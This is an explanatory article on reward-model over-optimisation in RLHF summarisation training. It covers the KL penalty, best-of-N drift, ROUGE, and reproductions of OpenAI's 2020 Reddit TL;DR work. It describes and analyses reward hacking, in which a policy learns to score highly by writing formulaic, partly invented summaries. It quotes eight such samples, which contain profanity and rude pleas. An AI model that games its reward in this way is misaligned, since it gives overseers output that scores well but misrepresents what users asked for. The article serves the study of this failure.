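# Over-optimisation of a learned reward model in summarisation, and the penalty term that limits it

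## Training a summariser against a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for good output. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its outputs score well under the second model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it as one of three kinds of training that developers now apply to a model that has learned to predict text. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

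Summarisation suits the method because readers can tell a good summary from a bad one far more easily than they can define the difference. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts word overlap with a human-written reference summary and tracks human judgement poorly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained summarisers on human comparisons of summaries, and their labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries. The team also varied how hard they trained. The hardest training produced text that the reward model rated highly and people disliked, some of it ending in a rude plea. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they usually limit it by penalising the summariser for diverging from the model that training began with.

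### The task and the three stages

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts from the website Reddit, each with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary by the person who wrote the post. They filtered these down to 123,169 posts whose summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and held back about 5% for validation. They limited the length because a longer summary can cover more of the post and win a comparison for that reason alone. They decided against the more common dataset of news articles because copying works too well on it. Their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The trained summarisers had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

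Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. The team took models that had learned to predict internet text and trained them further to predict the human-written summaries. This produces the starting model, which summarises competently but is limited by its training objective. Because the objective rewards matching the reference text, it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it trains the model to imitate careless human summaries as well as good ones.

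Next comes the reward model. Labellers, about 80 contractors in all, read a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better; the team released 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for post x and summary y. Training minimises this loss, averaged over the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

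Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores one summary 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. The loss for that pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the labeller does choose it, and about 1.31 if the labeller chooses the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other, and enough such cases will reverse their order. The predicted probability would be 50% for a gap of 0 and 88% for a gap of 2.

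This way of turning score gaps into choice probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe as standard in RLHF. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the OpenAI team set it by shifting the scores until the reference summaries averaged 0. The 73% is a prediction and can be wrong. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole pipeline with openly available models and found that their reward models were right more often when the score gap was larger, but that the predicted probabilities did not closely match how often the models were right.

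The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model in training is now the policy, meaning a probability distribution over summaries for each post, and it begins as an exact copy of the starting model. The algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It runs in a loop:

1. The policy writes summaries for a batch of posts (512 at a time for the 1.3B model).
2. The reward model reads each finished summary and returns one score for the whole of it.
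3. A separate network, the value function, supplies an estimate of the reward to expect at each point in the text.
4. PPO raises the probability of tokens in summaries that beat the estimate and lowers it for tokens in summaries that fell short, with a cap on how far one update can go.

The loop ran for a million summaries, and no human read any of them during training. This stage also needed no reference summaries, so the team could draw posts from a larger pool of 287,790. The policy learned about quality only through the reward model's score, called the proxy score because it stands in for human judgement.

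### The penalised reward

PPO does not maximise the proxy score alone. The full reward in the OpenAI experiments was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

The first term is the proxy score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes exactly summary y when given post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, which stays fixed throughout, would write it. The logarithm is natural. β, the KL coefficient, is a positive number that scales the penalty for departing from the starting model, so a smaller β allows more drift. The main runs used β = 0.05.

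If the policy has made a summary with a proxy score of 2 about 22,000 times more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is roughly 10, the penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the reward is 1.5. At this β, one extra unit of proxy score offsets the penalty on 20 extra units of log-ratio. The penalty is fairly permissive, since it allows that much extra movement from the starting model for a summary that the reward model predicts will beat the old one 73% of the time.

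The reward model gives one score per summary, but the penalty can be applied at each token, because the log-ratio of a whole summary is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In one summary from Huang and colleagues' training logs, the reward model contributes 4.50 at the token that marks the end, and every other token receives only a small penalty value. The policy therefore gets feedback on its drift at each token but on the summary's quality only at the end.

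Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for including the penalty term. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy exploring and makes it less likely to collapse onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on.

### KL divergence

For a single summary the log-ratio can be negative, in which case the "penalty" is a small bonus. Its average over summaries that the policy itself writes is never negative, and this average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model:

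KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = average of log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

The average full reward is the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, which is why the subtracted term is usually called the KL penalty. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats.

A case with two possible outputs shows how the quantity behaves. Let the starting model write summary A or summary B with probability 0.5 each, and let training move the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is

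0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the policy always writes A, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Dropping an option that the starting model often wrote therefore produces only a small divergence. The divergence is much larger when the policy adopts something the starting model almost never wrote. For example, if A had a starting probability of only 0.01 and the policy comes to write it 99% of the time, the divergence is about 4.5 nats. The order of the two distributions also matters. Averaging over the starting model's outputs in the first example, with the ratio inverted, gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.368. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call the version that averages over the policy's outputs the reverse KL divergence, and RLHF normally uses this version.

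Real summaries have dozens of tokens, so the divergence is larger. The final 1.3B policy ended 18 nats from its starting model, and the final 6.7B policy ended 14 nats from its own. At 18 nats, a typical summary from the trained policy is about 66 million times more probable under that policy than under the starting model. Spread evenly over 48 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.45 per token. Both were good models, so a drift of this size is compatible with better summaries. No single threshold in nats marks the point where training goes wrong for every model and dataset.

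### A penalty in the reward or an auxiliary loss

Some papers describe the KL term as part of the reward and others as an additional or auxiliary loss. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), for example, introduces it as an additional loss term with weight β. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Training software minimises a loss, and maximising "score minus β times KL" is the same problem as minimising "minus score plus β times KL". An auxiliary term is then any part of the objective other than the proxy score, whether the objective is written as a reward or a loss.

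In code, the placement of the penalty term changes the gradient. PPO-style RLHF puts the term in the reward, so the software treats the log-ratio as a plain number attached to a sampled summary, and the update makes that summary less probable in proportion to that number. The newer algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) puts the term in the loss, so the software differentiates the estimate of the divergence directly. But it cannot differentiate through sampling, so part of the true gradient is missing.

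Placing the plain log-ratio in the loss loses the penalty's entire gradient. The average gradient of log π over outputs drawn from π is exactly zero, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the parameters are. Shah and colleagues derive this and conclude that a log-ratio in the loss should, on average, act like no penalty at all. When they tried it on mathematics problems, training became unstable at several values of β. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that, in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the naive estimate failed to enforce the limit at any β. GRPO implementations use a different estimate, which Shah and colleagues found to give a biased gradient but stable training. Of the four combinations of estimate and placement they examined, only the plain log-ratio in the reward, as used in the 2020 summarisation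 work, gave an unbiased gradient. A published β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the penalty was in the reward or the loss.

The limit can also be a budget. Aouad and colleagues maximise the average proxy score subject to a KL divergence of at most K, without using β. Some recent work drops the penalty term altogether. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large reasoning runs that trained successfully without it. One of its two examples took its rewards from fixed rules rather than a model of human preference, so that example is weak evidence about a summariser scored only by a learned reward model.

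### What the training achieved

In the main test, labellers saw a model's summary beside the reference summary for the same post and chose the one they preferred. They chose the summary from the 1.3B model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. OpenAI reports a figure of about 70% for the 6.7B model trained on human feedback.

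Length explains some of this result, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies drifted towards the maximum length allowed. After a statistical correction for length, the rate at which labellers preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to the references fell from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain remained. On a separate seven-point scale for overall quality, labellers gave that model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. Although its feedback training included no news articles, its summaries of them were close in quality to those of an equally large model fine-tuned on news summaries.

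The references were Reddit users' own summaries, not professionals', so beating them is a lower bar than "better than human" suggests. The team also did not test how well a model would do if the same money were spent on carefully written example summaries. Still, Huang and colleagues broadly reproduced the result. They found the same improvement with model size, and the language model GPT-3.5, which they used as the judge, preferred their best 6.9B policy to the references nearly 80% of the time.

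So the reward model captured enough about what people want for a small model trained against it to overtake a much larger one. The later failure needs explaining because a useless reward model would have failed from the first step.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training past the point where the proxy score rises while true quality falls. Aouad and colleagues define it in nearly the same way and class it as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Identifying over-optimisation requires an independent judgement of quality to compare with the proxy score, and the two must move in opposite directions. If quality is still improving and the proxy score merely overstates the improvement, the definition does not apply.

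In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, two of the 1B training runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and earned a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The pattern is not limited to summarisation or PPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

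Several neighbouring problems look similar and have different causes. Ordinary overfitting is the most familiar: a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimised policy does well on new posts too, if the proxy score is the measure. Indeed the standard way to study the effect, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes it, is to compare the proxy score with a trusted "gold" score on prompts held out from training. The reward model need not have overfitted in the usual sense either. It can predict labellers' choices perfectly well on fresh pairs of normal summaries and go wrong only on the abnormal ones that the policy has learned to write. (Stiennon and colleagues do use the word "overfits" for what their policies did, which has not helped.)

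Loss of variety is a separate problem from over-optimisation, although the KL penalty acts on both. If a reward model agreed with people perfectly, a policy trained against it without limit would write the single best summary for each post every time. It would lose all variety without any loss of quality. Conversely, a policy could produce many different bad summaries that all score well.

Over-optimisation can also be confused with poor judgement by the raters. In an earlier OpenAI project on learning from human preferences, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre, and the trained models learned the same preferences. A more accurate reward model would have matched those preferences more closely. For the 2020 work, the team trained and monitored its labellers closely. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about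 as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Showing the final summaries to the labellers whose choices trained the reward model can distinguish the two problems. The labellers will approve of the summaries if their own standards are at fault, but if the policy has over-optimised, they will reject summaries that the reward model scores near the top.

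## The over-optimised summaries and their rude endings

Stiennon and colleagues end their appendix with eight summaries from an over-optimised policy, each beside the reference summary for the same post. They had trained policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, rm3, varying the KL coefficient to get different distances from the starting model. The over-optimised policy ended about 250 nats away, compared with 18 for their final 1.3B policy. Spread evenly over 48 tokens, 250 nats makes each token about 180 times more probable than it was under the starting model. At the main runs' β of 0.05, the penalty would have subtracted 12.5 from the proxy score, so the penalty on this policy was presumably much weaker.

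### Two of the eight

The table splits two of the summaries into their parts. The misspellings are in the original.

| | Gymnastics post | Fridge post |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary (paraphrased) | A 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. | The landlord has not repaired a fridge that broke a month ago, despite many discussions. The tenant wants a cold beer and asks what to do. |
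| Over-optimised summary: the complaint | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" |
| The aggravating circumstance | "citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" | "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" |
| The harm | "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise?" | "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise?" |
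| The plea | "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls" | "want change this dumbass shitty ass landlord behavior now please pls halp" |

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes the whole gymnastics post, so a reader can check the summary against it. The writer already cycles, surfs and snowboards. He has always wanted to do gymnastics, thinks it would let him practise flips in a controlled setting, and asks whether 28 is too old to start. The over-optimised summary keeps his age, his sex, the hobby and his interest in it, but omits his question. Almost everything else in it is invented. He mentions no logistical reasons for waiting, no damage to his fitness, no studies and no policy he wants changed.

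The announcement also shows two ordinary summaries of the post, and in both he asks whether it is too late for him. In one, he asks whether it is too late given that he lives in San Jose, which is a silly mistake, but someone who read only that summary would still know what he wanted.

The fridge summary is closer to its post and keeps the landlord, the fridge and the missing repair. But it turns the discussions into a compromise offer, omits the month and the beer, and mentions financial harm to the lease, which the reference summary does not.

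### One template, filled in eight times

All eight summaries contain "???", "despite", "negatively effecting", "dumbass" and "pls". All eight also contain "thoght wise" or "thoghtwise", which makes no sense in context. Seven have "want change this dumbass", and the other has "regret this dumbass". Six have "stubbornly", one has "insistently" and one has "obsessively". Six mention an attempt at compromise, five end in "pls halp", and four misspell "postpones" in the same way.

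The shared wording amounts to a form with blanks:

*[someone] stubbornly [does something] despite [an attempt at compromise]??? negatively effecting [something that matters] thoght wise? want change this dumbass [behaviour] pls halp*

The policy fills the blanks with details from each post, such as a landlord and a fridge, a roommate and her rent, or a girlfriend and her ex. Random noise would not put these details in the right places or produce the same odd misspelling for four unrelated posts. Other over-trained systems have produced gibberish or truncated text, but these summaries have a regular structure and, as Stiennon and colleagues put it, "still reflect the rough gist of the post".

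Summaries in this form present a quarrel in which somebody is being obstinate, the writer has tried to be reasonable, and the behaviour has to stop. That suits much of the dataset, since about two-thirds of the posts concern relationships or relationship advice, and it also suits the posts about the landlord and the roommate. When a post contains no quarrel, the summary invents one, so the would-be gymnast is presented as the obstinate party. Someone who was laid off almost a year ago, is deep in debt and is struggling for motivation becomes a "kid" who postpones looking for work "citing medical reasons". A person who is tired of being asked about old scars pleads to change "behavior of mine", as if the questions were the writer's own fault. A girlfriend who covers her own tracks online becomes one who is "obsessively snooping through personal stuff".

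For those posts, the only check is the reference summary, which leaves out some of the post's details, so some details that seem invented may have a basis in the post. But it is unlikely that six of these eight people had tried to negotiate a compromise, since one of the six was out of work and another was being asked about scars.

A person can reject such a summary without reading the post, because its spelling and grammar are bad and it insults somebody. The guide for the team's labellers defined a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand and free of English errors. The gymnastics summary is also inaccurate. It makes several substantial claims that the post does not support, and the guide set an accuracy score of 4 out of 7 for a summary with at least one such claim.

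### How well the reward models judged ordinary text

The final reward models did well on the team's tests. In one test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. The 1.3B reward model preferred the edited version 79.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 82.8%, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. In another test, the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, so that, for instance, a tenant would be refusing to repair the landlord's fridge. The 1.3B model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the 6.7B model 97.2%.

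The two reward models were trained only on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, but they also worked on news articles. They agreed with labellers on 62.4% and 66.5% of news comparisons, while labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%.

The 6.7B reward model was worse than people at picking the improved summary when the edit had also made it shorter. It preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. When the edit made the summary longer, the model did about as well as people, preferring the improved version 89.2% of the time against their 88.6%. These last two figures come from the appendix, which breaks the same test down further and has slightly different totals.

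The reward model also agreed with labellers less often on summaries from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The 1.3B reward model agreed with labellers 67.5% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7B supervised model. Agreement fell to 57.4% when both came from the 6.7B model trained on human feedback, even though that policy was only 14 nats from its starting model. Part of this drop occurred because the second kind of pair was harder to judge, and agreement among the labellers themselves fell from about 71% to about 60%.

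These results are for the final reward models, whereas the eight summaries came from training against rm3. The team trained rm3 on roughly three-quarters as much data as its 1.3B successor, and most of its comparisons involved human references and summaries from supervised models. The most heavily optimised summaries in that data came from a policy 1.8 nats from its starting model and from best-of-63 sampling. Best-of-63 sampling draws 63 summaries and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a divergence of about 3.2 nats. At 250 nats, the policy was writing text unlike anything in those comparisons. For the final reward models, the team added more than 8,000 comparisons with summaries from policies 9 and 19 nats from the starting model, still far below 250.

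The good test results are therefore consistent with the bad summaries. In the tests, the reward models chose between an ordinary summary and a slightly better or worse one, and never saw formulaic, insulting summaries like those that over-optimisation produced.

### Where the rude ending may have come from

Stiennon and colleagues do not explain the ending. They say that reward models in general are imperfect because they have limited capacity and are trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. This accounts for errors of some kind, but not for this particular one. The explanations below are conjecture, although the paper contains relevant evidence.

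The length bias is the simplest candidate explanation for the endings, which are pleas of 8 to 13 words. If the reward model gives too much credit for length, a policy that has already covered the post can still increase its reward by adding words until it reaches the limit. This would explain why the summaries have an ending at all, but not why it is a plea or why it is rude.

A second possible cause is the labellers' guide, which had labellers judge whether a summary serves the same purpose as the post. The instructions on coverage used asking for advice as the example of a purpose. Many posts ask for advice, so labellers following the guide would tend to favour summaries that kept the request, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward a request for help wherever it appeared. The eight over-optimised summaries fit this account, since all of them end in a plea, while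 only four of the eight reference summaries end in a question.

There is also some direct evidence for this. The team took reference summaries from r/tifu, a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A good reward model should prefer the original. The 6.7B model did so 74.5% of the time, but the 1.3B model did so only 34.3% of the time.

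In that test the request also made the summary longer, so length could be part of the reason. Another test suggests it is not the whole reason. When the team compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the 1.3B model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time. Repetition is an especially obvious kind of padding, so this does not rule out length. Both results also come from the final 1.3B reward model, and rm3 may have behaved differently. Even so, a learned preference for requests seems to explain the pleas at the end of the summaries better than length does.

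The swearing is harder to explain. The guide asked labellers to consider whether a summary matched the style of the post, which might have led the reward model to favour informal or heated language. The team had also filtered out reference summaries above a certain level of profanity. The comparisons may therefore have contained few swear words, giving rm3 little chance to learn that people dislike them in a summary.

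It is also possible that the swearing never raised the score. PPO works from one score for the whole summary, so it also reinforces tokens that contributed nothing to a high score. If some early high-scoring summaries happened to contain a swear word, training could have made that word more common. A strong KL penalty would make the word less common again, because the starting model rarely writes it, but a weak penalty would have little effect.

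### A test that would separate the explanations

Someone with access to rm3 could test these ideas by taking ordinary summaries and adding different endings of the same length in tokens:

- a polite request for advice
- the rude plea
- the rude language without any request
- one more true fact from the post

The summaries should cover both posts that ask for advice and posts that do not. If length is the cause, all four endings should raise the score by about the same amount. If the reward model has learned to reward requests, the polite request should raise it more than the extra fact does. If the request also raises the score on the r/tifu stories, the model rewards it regardless of the post's purpose. The swearing itself raises the score if the rude plea scores higher than the polite one. Otherwise, the swearing probably appeared by accident.

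The same person should then remove or soften the pleas in the eight over-optimised summaries and score them again. A plea may affect the reward model's score differently after normal prose than after garbled text like "thoght wise?".

The code released with the paper, OpenAI's *summarize from feedback*, includes a command for scoring summaries with rm4, the final 1.3B reward model. Running it would be a useful first check, but rm4's training data included comparisons that rm3's did not, so a null result would not settle what happened in 2020.

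OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar investigation of a later verbal habit, in which some of the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff compared the reward scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither. One reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, which made it a likely source of the habit. But outputs with and without these words can also differ in other ways, such as how playful they are. Adding matched endings to the same summary avoids that problem.

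Even a clear result would show only which feature the reward model had overvalued, not how the mistake arose. Lambert lists several possible sources of error, including a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences, overfitting while training it, and errors in optimising the policy. He writes that it is an open research question which of them produce failures like this.

### Eight samples as evidence

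These samples show that a policy trained against a learned reward model can come to write summaries that almost any reader would reject, while still picking out the people and objects in each post. The repeated phrases make it hard to dismiss the samples as a few unlucky outputs. If the policy had written this way only occasionally, the team would have had to search for eight examples with so many phrases in common.

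These eight samples don't show how often the policy wrote this way. Stiennon and colleagues describe one set of samples in their appendix, from their ordinary models, as not cherry-picked, but they don't say this about these eight. They also print no proxy scores beside them, so we can only infer from how the policy was trained that each one scored well. All eight come from one policy trained against one reward model. A second run with a different random seed might have settled on another form, perhaps a polite one, which would have been harder to spot. Samples from a single point at 250 nats also can't show where between there and the starting model the summaries began to get worse. To find that, people have to rate summaries from policies at several distances.

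## Human ratings as optimisation increases

Stiennon and colleagues collected such ratings for the policies they had trained against rm3 at different values of β. Labellers chose between each policy's summaries and the reference summaries. The reward model's scores also predict these choices, so each policy has a predicted and an actual preference rate.

Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the rate at which they preferred the summaries fell behind the rate the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences". The paper shows this in a graph, but its text doesn't give the drift or the preference rate at the peak. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reports that the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. If "best" means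 best according to labellers, which is the natural reading, quality peaked at a score that only about one in a hundred human-written summaries exceeds.

Over-optimisation begins where the actual human preference rate starts to fall, not where it first lags behind the prediction. At the far end of the curve, the reward model's score is anti-correlated with human preference. This is worse than an uninformative score, because someone choosing between two policies there would do better to take the one with the lower score. The comparison is between whole policies, so it doesn't show that the reward model would misrank two summaries from the same policy.

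Random mistakes by labellers can't explain the rise and fall. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time in the team's main evaluation, but random errors only pull the measured preference rate towards 50%, without changing the order of the policies. If labellers pick the wrong summary 20% of the time, a policy that is truly better than the reference in 90% of pairs will be preferred in 74%, and one that is better in 10% will be preferred in 26%. A gradual change in the labellers' standards could distort the results more, so the team included comparisons between supervised summaries and references in most batches. The preference rate on these stayed roughly constant.

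Human comparisons are also expensive, which limits how many points on the curve researchers can measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a fixed reward model in place of human raters.

### β and drift

The 2020 team's appendix lists the β and final drift of three policies trained against rm3. The table below adds the policy that produced the rude summaries, whose β is not in that list. The per-token columns divide the drift by 48, the maximum summary length, so their values are slightly too low for shorter summaries.

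| β | Drift (nats) | Drift per token (nats) | Typical increase in a token's probability | Average penalty (β × drift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.08 | 1.08 times | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.20 | 1.2 times | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.40 | 1.5 times | 0.95 |
| not listed | 250 | 5.2 | 180 times | – |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 let the policy drift five times as far. The average penalty also rose, because the extra drift increased the proxy score by more than it increased the penalty.

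The penalties put rough limits on how much higher the 19-nat policy's average proxy score was. At β = 0.05, the penalty for its extra 15.2 nats was 0.76, so they should have raised the score by at least 0.76. At β = 0.10, the penalty would have been 1.52, and training stopped before reaching 19 nats, so the increase should have been less than 1.52. A score gap in that range corresponds to a prediction that labellers would prefer the 19-nat policy's summary between 68% and 82% of the time.

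This calculation assumes that each run reached the best trade-off available at its β, which PPO may not do. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, calculated the optimum for a simpler task and found their policies well short of it after 2 million samples. (This is the earlier OpenAI project whose labellers gave high marks to mediocre summaries.)

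Runs with the same β can drift by different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. Huang and colleagues used the 2020 team's β of 0.05 for all their runs, yet the two 1B runs that went wrong drifted roughly three and five times as far as the final 1.3B policy of 2020. Drift also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β. Drift is therefore a better measure than β of how strongly a policy has been optimised, at least among policies trained in the same way.

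### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling optimises against a reward model without training the policy. It draws N summaries from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Increasing N strengthens the optimisation, as lowering β does in PPO.

The usual formula for its drift is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the starting model can be derived by ranking everything the model might write for a post by proxy score. Let u be a summary's position in that ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N × u^(N−1). This is also the ratio of a summary's probability under best-of-N sampling to its probability under the starting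 model. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm, log N + (N − 1) log u, over best-of-N draws. Since log u averages −1/N over those draws, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-N drifts from the starting model slowly as N grows, by 1.2 nats at N = 8, 3.2 at N = 64 and 6.6 at N = 2,048. Reaching the 18 nats of the final 1.3B policy would take about 180 million summaries per post, and reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109. Best-of-N can only return summaries that the starting model has written, so in practice it will not produce "stubbornly postponees" unless the starting model already writes that way.

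The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the drift, although several earlier papers had claimed it was the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

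The formula is accurate when every possible output is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For N = 2,048, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if no summary has a probability above about 1 in 84 million. A 48-token summary is that improbable if its tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.68, so the formula is probably adequate for most Reddit posts. It would be less reliable for a post with one obvious short summary.

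Stiennon and colleagues also found that, at the same average reward, labellers judged PPO and best-of-N summaries to be similar in quality, although the PPO policy had drifted further. They report this result without showing the data. The error in the formula can't explain PPO's greater drift, because it can only overstate best-of-N's drift. A difference in sampling might explain a little of it. The team sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, and the formula measures drift from that sharpened distribution.

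If the result holds, drift alone does not determine quality. PPO can drift far from the starting model by changing things that affect neither the score nor the reader's opinion, such as always choosing one of two synonyms. Best-of-N changes the probability of a summary only according to its score. A developer who knows how many nats are safe for one method therefore knows little about how many are safe for the other.

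### Optimising ROUGE

Over-optimisation also occurs when the measure is a fixed formula such as ROUGE, which scores word overlap, rather than a learned model. The team used best-of-N to compare ROUGE with their reward models. Best-of-N suits this comparison because it uses only the order of the scores. PPO would have needed a separate β for each measure, since ROUGE and a reward model score on different scales.

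The team drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B starting model and had labellers compare the highest-scoring ones with the references. They scored the summaries with ROUGE and with three reward models (the final 1.3B and 6.7B models and the earlier rm3). Labellers' preference for the selected summaries peaked with less optimisation under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. The results also suggest that quality fell much faster under ROUGE after the peak.

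Part of the difference in height comes from how ROUGE works. The summary with the highest possible overlap is the reference itself, and a labeller comparing the reference with an identical copy would pick the copy half the time. Perfectly optimising ROUGE would therefore give a preference rate of 50%, while a reward model has no such ceiling. The fall after the peak is more informative, because labellers liked the summaries less as overlap increased, when the summaries should have become more like the references and the rate should have approached 50%.

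ROUGE was a weak predictor of labellers' preferences even before it was optimised. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the model trained on human feedback. The reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between summaries from the model trained on human feedback. A learned reward model could thus be optimised further than ROUGE before the summaries got worse.

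### A reproduction judged by GPT-3.5

The reproduction by Huang and colleagues covers the same Reddit task but did not measure the human curve again. They kept β fixed, trained policies of three sizes with four random seeds each, and used GPT-3.5 as the only judge. For each post, GPT-3.5 compared two summaries in random order and chose the better one for accuracy, coverage and coherence. It gave low ratings to the two 1B policies that drifted furthest, which agrees with the human result at those points but does not show the rise in ratings before the fall.

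The text from one of those policies looks nothing like the 2020 samples, though the dataset was the same and only the models differed. The policy ran its words together, and one summary about a friend who had blocked the writer on social media ended with "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated". The summary is polite, but it still ends with a request for advice. One sample can't establish that reward models trained on this data overvalue such requests, but it fits that explanation better than any that depends on the swearing.

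Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with those of the judge, GPT-3.5, on the same pairs. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, while the 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time. A policy trained against a 1B reward model could therefore do badly with GPT-3.5 partly because the reward model and GPT-3.5 disagreed from the start, even without over-optimisation. This disagreement is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people would also reject the run-together text.

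GPT-3.5 also preferred the trained policies' summaries more often when they were longer. The team could not tell whether GPT-3.5 is biased towards length or the longer summaries were better. If it is biased, it shares that bias with the 2020 reward models, and a judge that shares the reward model's errors will miss some of the damage from over-optimisation. Human labellers are a better check in this respect only if they don't have the same bias, and in 2020 they too tended to prefer longer summaries.

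### Labellers who preferred copying

If a policy exploits a weakness that the labellers share with the reward model, the labellers' ratings rise along with the proxy score. The 2019 project shows how hard it can be to distinguish this from real improvement.

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on Reddit posts and on news articles, each with 60,000 human labels. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers nevertheless preferred the models' summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries, choosing them 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

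The labellers had some reason for this, because the copying models were more accurate. The team checked 30 summaries of each kind, and the copying models made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A version that began with supervised training copied much less, and only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries met the same standard. The labellers' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so on this reading the policy's behaviour fit the instructions.

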